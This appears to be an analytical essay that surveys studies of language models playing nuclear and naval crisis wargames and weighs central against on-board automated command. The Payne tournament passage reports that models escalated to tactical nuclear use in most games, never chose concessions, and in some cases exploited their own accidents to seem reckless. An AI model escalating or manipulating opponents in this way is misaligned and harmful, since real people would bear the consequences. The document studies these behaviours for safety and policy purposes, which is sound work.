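Language models can play far more wargames than people can. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models in simulations with eight invented nations, using the same model for all eight nations in each run. Each simulated day, every nation chose up to three of 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The simulations began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers.

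That study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave one crisis scenario to both 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and three OpenAI models that simulated such teams. In the scenario, an American carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and in the second of two moves an autonomous American weapon killed some of the militia by mistake. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine.

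The models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon pick targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and Lamparth and colleagues say the players' discussions had a "farcical harmony". An admiral who asked such a model how a hot-headed enemy commander would respond might therefore get the same answer as for any other commander.

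A cautious machine can also provoke a war. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan game in which China invaded when it faced a cautious council run by AI, but backed down when it faced a more aggressive human one. The human council decided not to defend two small islands by force, but it escorted ships through the Chinese blockade and told China it considered the attack on a US satellite an act of war. So a low reply multiple may stop an exchange from growing and still encourage the other side to start one.

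All these models are now old. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed recent tournament, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. The tournament ran for 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own.

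At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent reduced its level of escalation only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Against other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of those with one. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. Still, testers who saw only games without a deadline would have badly misjudged the model.

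Payne also included accidents, which sometimes replaced an action with a more severe one. The side that had the accident knew it was unintended, but its opponent saw only the action. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war this way, after choosing a less severe but already extreme action. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents, reasoning that the opponent would now think them reckless. Before accepting an enemy's apology for a stray shot, the admiral would have to consider whether the enemy was trying to exploit the accident.

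### What causes the escalation

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. A model could therefore escalate as a strategy for winning, even if it had no general tendency to favour nuclear war.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) reports a small test that supports this explanation. League and Dawson put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Then League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the game became nuclear. They ran each version only a few times. Their players could also write any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. League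 and Dawson say they can't tell which difference mattered, and propose a few hundred runs with one model to find out.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that models escalate because of the texts they are trained on. Writers on nuclear strategy have written much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept defeat or end a limited nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts seldom reach a model's training data. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why League and Dawson's players found peaceful ways out until their instructions changed, so instructions may matter as well as training.

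The ten boats' orders could make a similar difference. Software told to "keep the strait open" can succeed while enemy boats remain nearby, but software told to "end the enemy's interference" has a reason to continue until they have gone. If the enemy has given the same order, the two forces can't both succeed.

In a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined single decisions instead of whole games. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models to prompts based on 151 scenarios. In crises, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers were threats. Gemini chose not to escalate 58 per cent of the time, more often than any other model, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, at 1.9 per cent.

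Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they were advising North Korea. Three models were more likely to choose nuclear options when the prompt described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) has a model advise the only nuclear-armed side in the last round of a contest whose first nine rounds are fixed. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, some models recommended a strike far less often when the prompt had them reason in Japanese instead of English.

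This inconsistency weakens the hope that two sides could keep a crisis stable by studying each other's models. The admiral could buy the same model as the enemy, test it a thousand times and still not know how it would answer tonight under the enemy's secret instructions.

### What these games can say about command

Panda and Reddie argue that games between models show how models behave, not how people would manage a nuclear crisis. League and Dawson reply that machines are starting to influence real decisions, so their behaviour is worth studying in its own right. Both points are sound. The games are weak evidence of how an admiral would decide alone, but they are relevant when an admiral's staff asks a model for options.

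These games are much less informative about how to divide decisions between headquarters and boats. The model usually plays a government or its advisers, and no units lose contact or return fire before their leaders know about it. The games also proceed in turns, so a model that takes a minute to respond is at no disadvantage against one that takes a second. The results are relevant to machine decisions at the highest level, and as Payne writes, nobody proposes that language models should make nuclear decisions.

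A more useful experiment would put people in both headquarters and let software run the boats. Before play, each side's leaders would state privately how far they were willing to let a clash go. The researchers would then run the same incident with a program ashore and with programs on the boats, keeping the reply rule the same, and count how often the fighting passed the leaders' limits before they could intervene.

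### Secure nuclear forces and the pressure to strike first

A clash in the strait could grow quickly without becoming a nuclear war. Horowitz argues that AI's effect on stability depends above all on second-strike capability, a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Leaders who are confident that their missile submarines would survive have little reason to automate early warning or launch decisions, but those who fear losing all their nuclear weapons in a first strike may accept dangerous automation because they think it is their only chance of retaliating.

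The main counterargument is that AI could undermine that confidence by helping an enemy find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Horowitz doubts this will happen soon. A launcher can move after a sensor finds it and before a weapon arrives, and an attacker would have to track and hit nearly all of them at once. Underwater drones have little power and poor communications. He also argues that armed forces want weapons they can control, and that faster detection might give leaders more time to recognise a false alarm.

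This argument is more reassuring about nuclear war than about the strait. Two countries with secure nuclear forces can still fight at sea, and they may feel freer to do so because each expects the other to stop short of nuclear weapons. Horowitz acknowledges that fast conventional warfare could push leaders towards pre-delegation, and that a conventional attack may endanger nuclear forces if they share command systems with conventional forces. CSIS likewise warns against blinding a rival so thoroughly that it fears a nuclear attack has begun.

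RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office published in September, examines the non-nuclear systems directly. It defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage by force, including by striking first. The study found that command systems that are spread out and hard to disable can strengthen deterrence by helping a force respond when attacked. But opaque automation, pressure to decide faster, and dependence on commercial satellites and cables may outweigh that benefit. RAND's summary calls the current balance "potentially destabilising".

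In the strait, the admiral has a reason to attack first if one missile could destroy the headquarters and leave the boats useless. The enemy can work this out and may fire first to avoid the admiral's attack. Letting the boats make decisions reduces this pressure to pre-empt, because the force would keep working without the headquarters.

RAND also found that rivals may misread each other because they organise command differently. Officers in a centralised force may assume that headquarters ordered whatever boat 4 does, because their own force works that way. Officers in a force that gives units more freedom may dismiss a deliberate attack as local initiative. RAND considers shared research, joint experiments and crisis-communication channels more practical than a binding treaty for reducing such risks. RAND's conclusions are judgements about trends, not measured effects. A crisis channel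 between two capitals would still be too slow for the boats' first exchange.

### A program ashore or programs on the boats

Moving the program from the boats to the shore barely slows the exchange, because it adds only about 2 seconds to each reply while the link is good. The location has more effect on the size of the replies and on what the enemy chooses to attack.

When each boat runs its own program, the force can escalate even if every boat answers with less fire than the enemy used. Suppose an enemy burst hits boat 4, and boats 3, 4 and 5 each answer with half as much fire. The enemy then receives 1.5 times what it fired. If it replies with 0.8 times what it receives, its second burst is 1.2 times its first, and the exchange grows. A program ashore could assign the reply to one boat, as it assigns targets, which would reduce the enemy's second burst to 0.4 times its first.

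A central program has the opposite weakness, because it can link unrelated events. Ten boats might each treat a collision or a warning shot as a minor local incident. A program ashore that combines their reports may classify them as a coordinated attack, and it can respond with weapons no boat carries, such as missiles against the enemy's harbour. Sometimes it will be right, since a careful enemy could disguise an attack as a series of small incidents, but an error can escalate minor incidents at sea into an attack on land.

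Central control also gives the enemy a reason to attack the shore. In RAND's 2020 game, the first American move was to cut a carrier off from China's central AI. An enemy that wants to stop ten boats with one attack would target the building they are directed from, where people work. Deaths there could change the conflict as the submarine crew's deaths changed the game. If the boats decide for themselves, the enemy has to deal with them one at a time, and the fight is more likely to stay between machines. But the admiral may then be unable to stop the boats if the enemy jams the link.

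The admiral can prevent the boats from multiplying their replies even without a link, by allowing only the boat under attack to fire back. That keeps the force's multiple at 0.5 in the example, but if three enemy boats attack boat 4 together, boats 3 and 5 may not fire to defend it.
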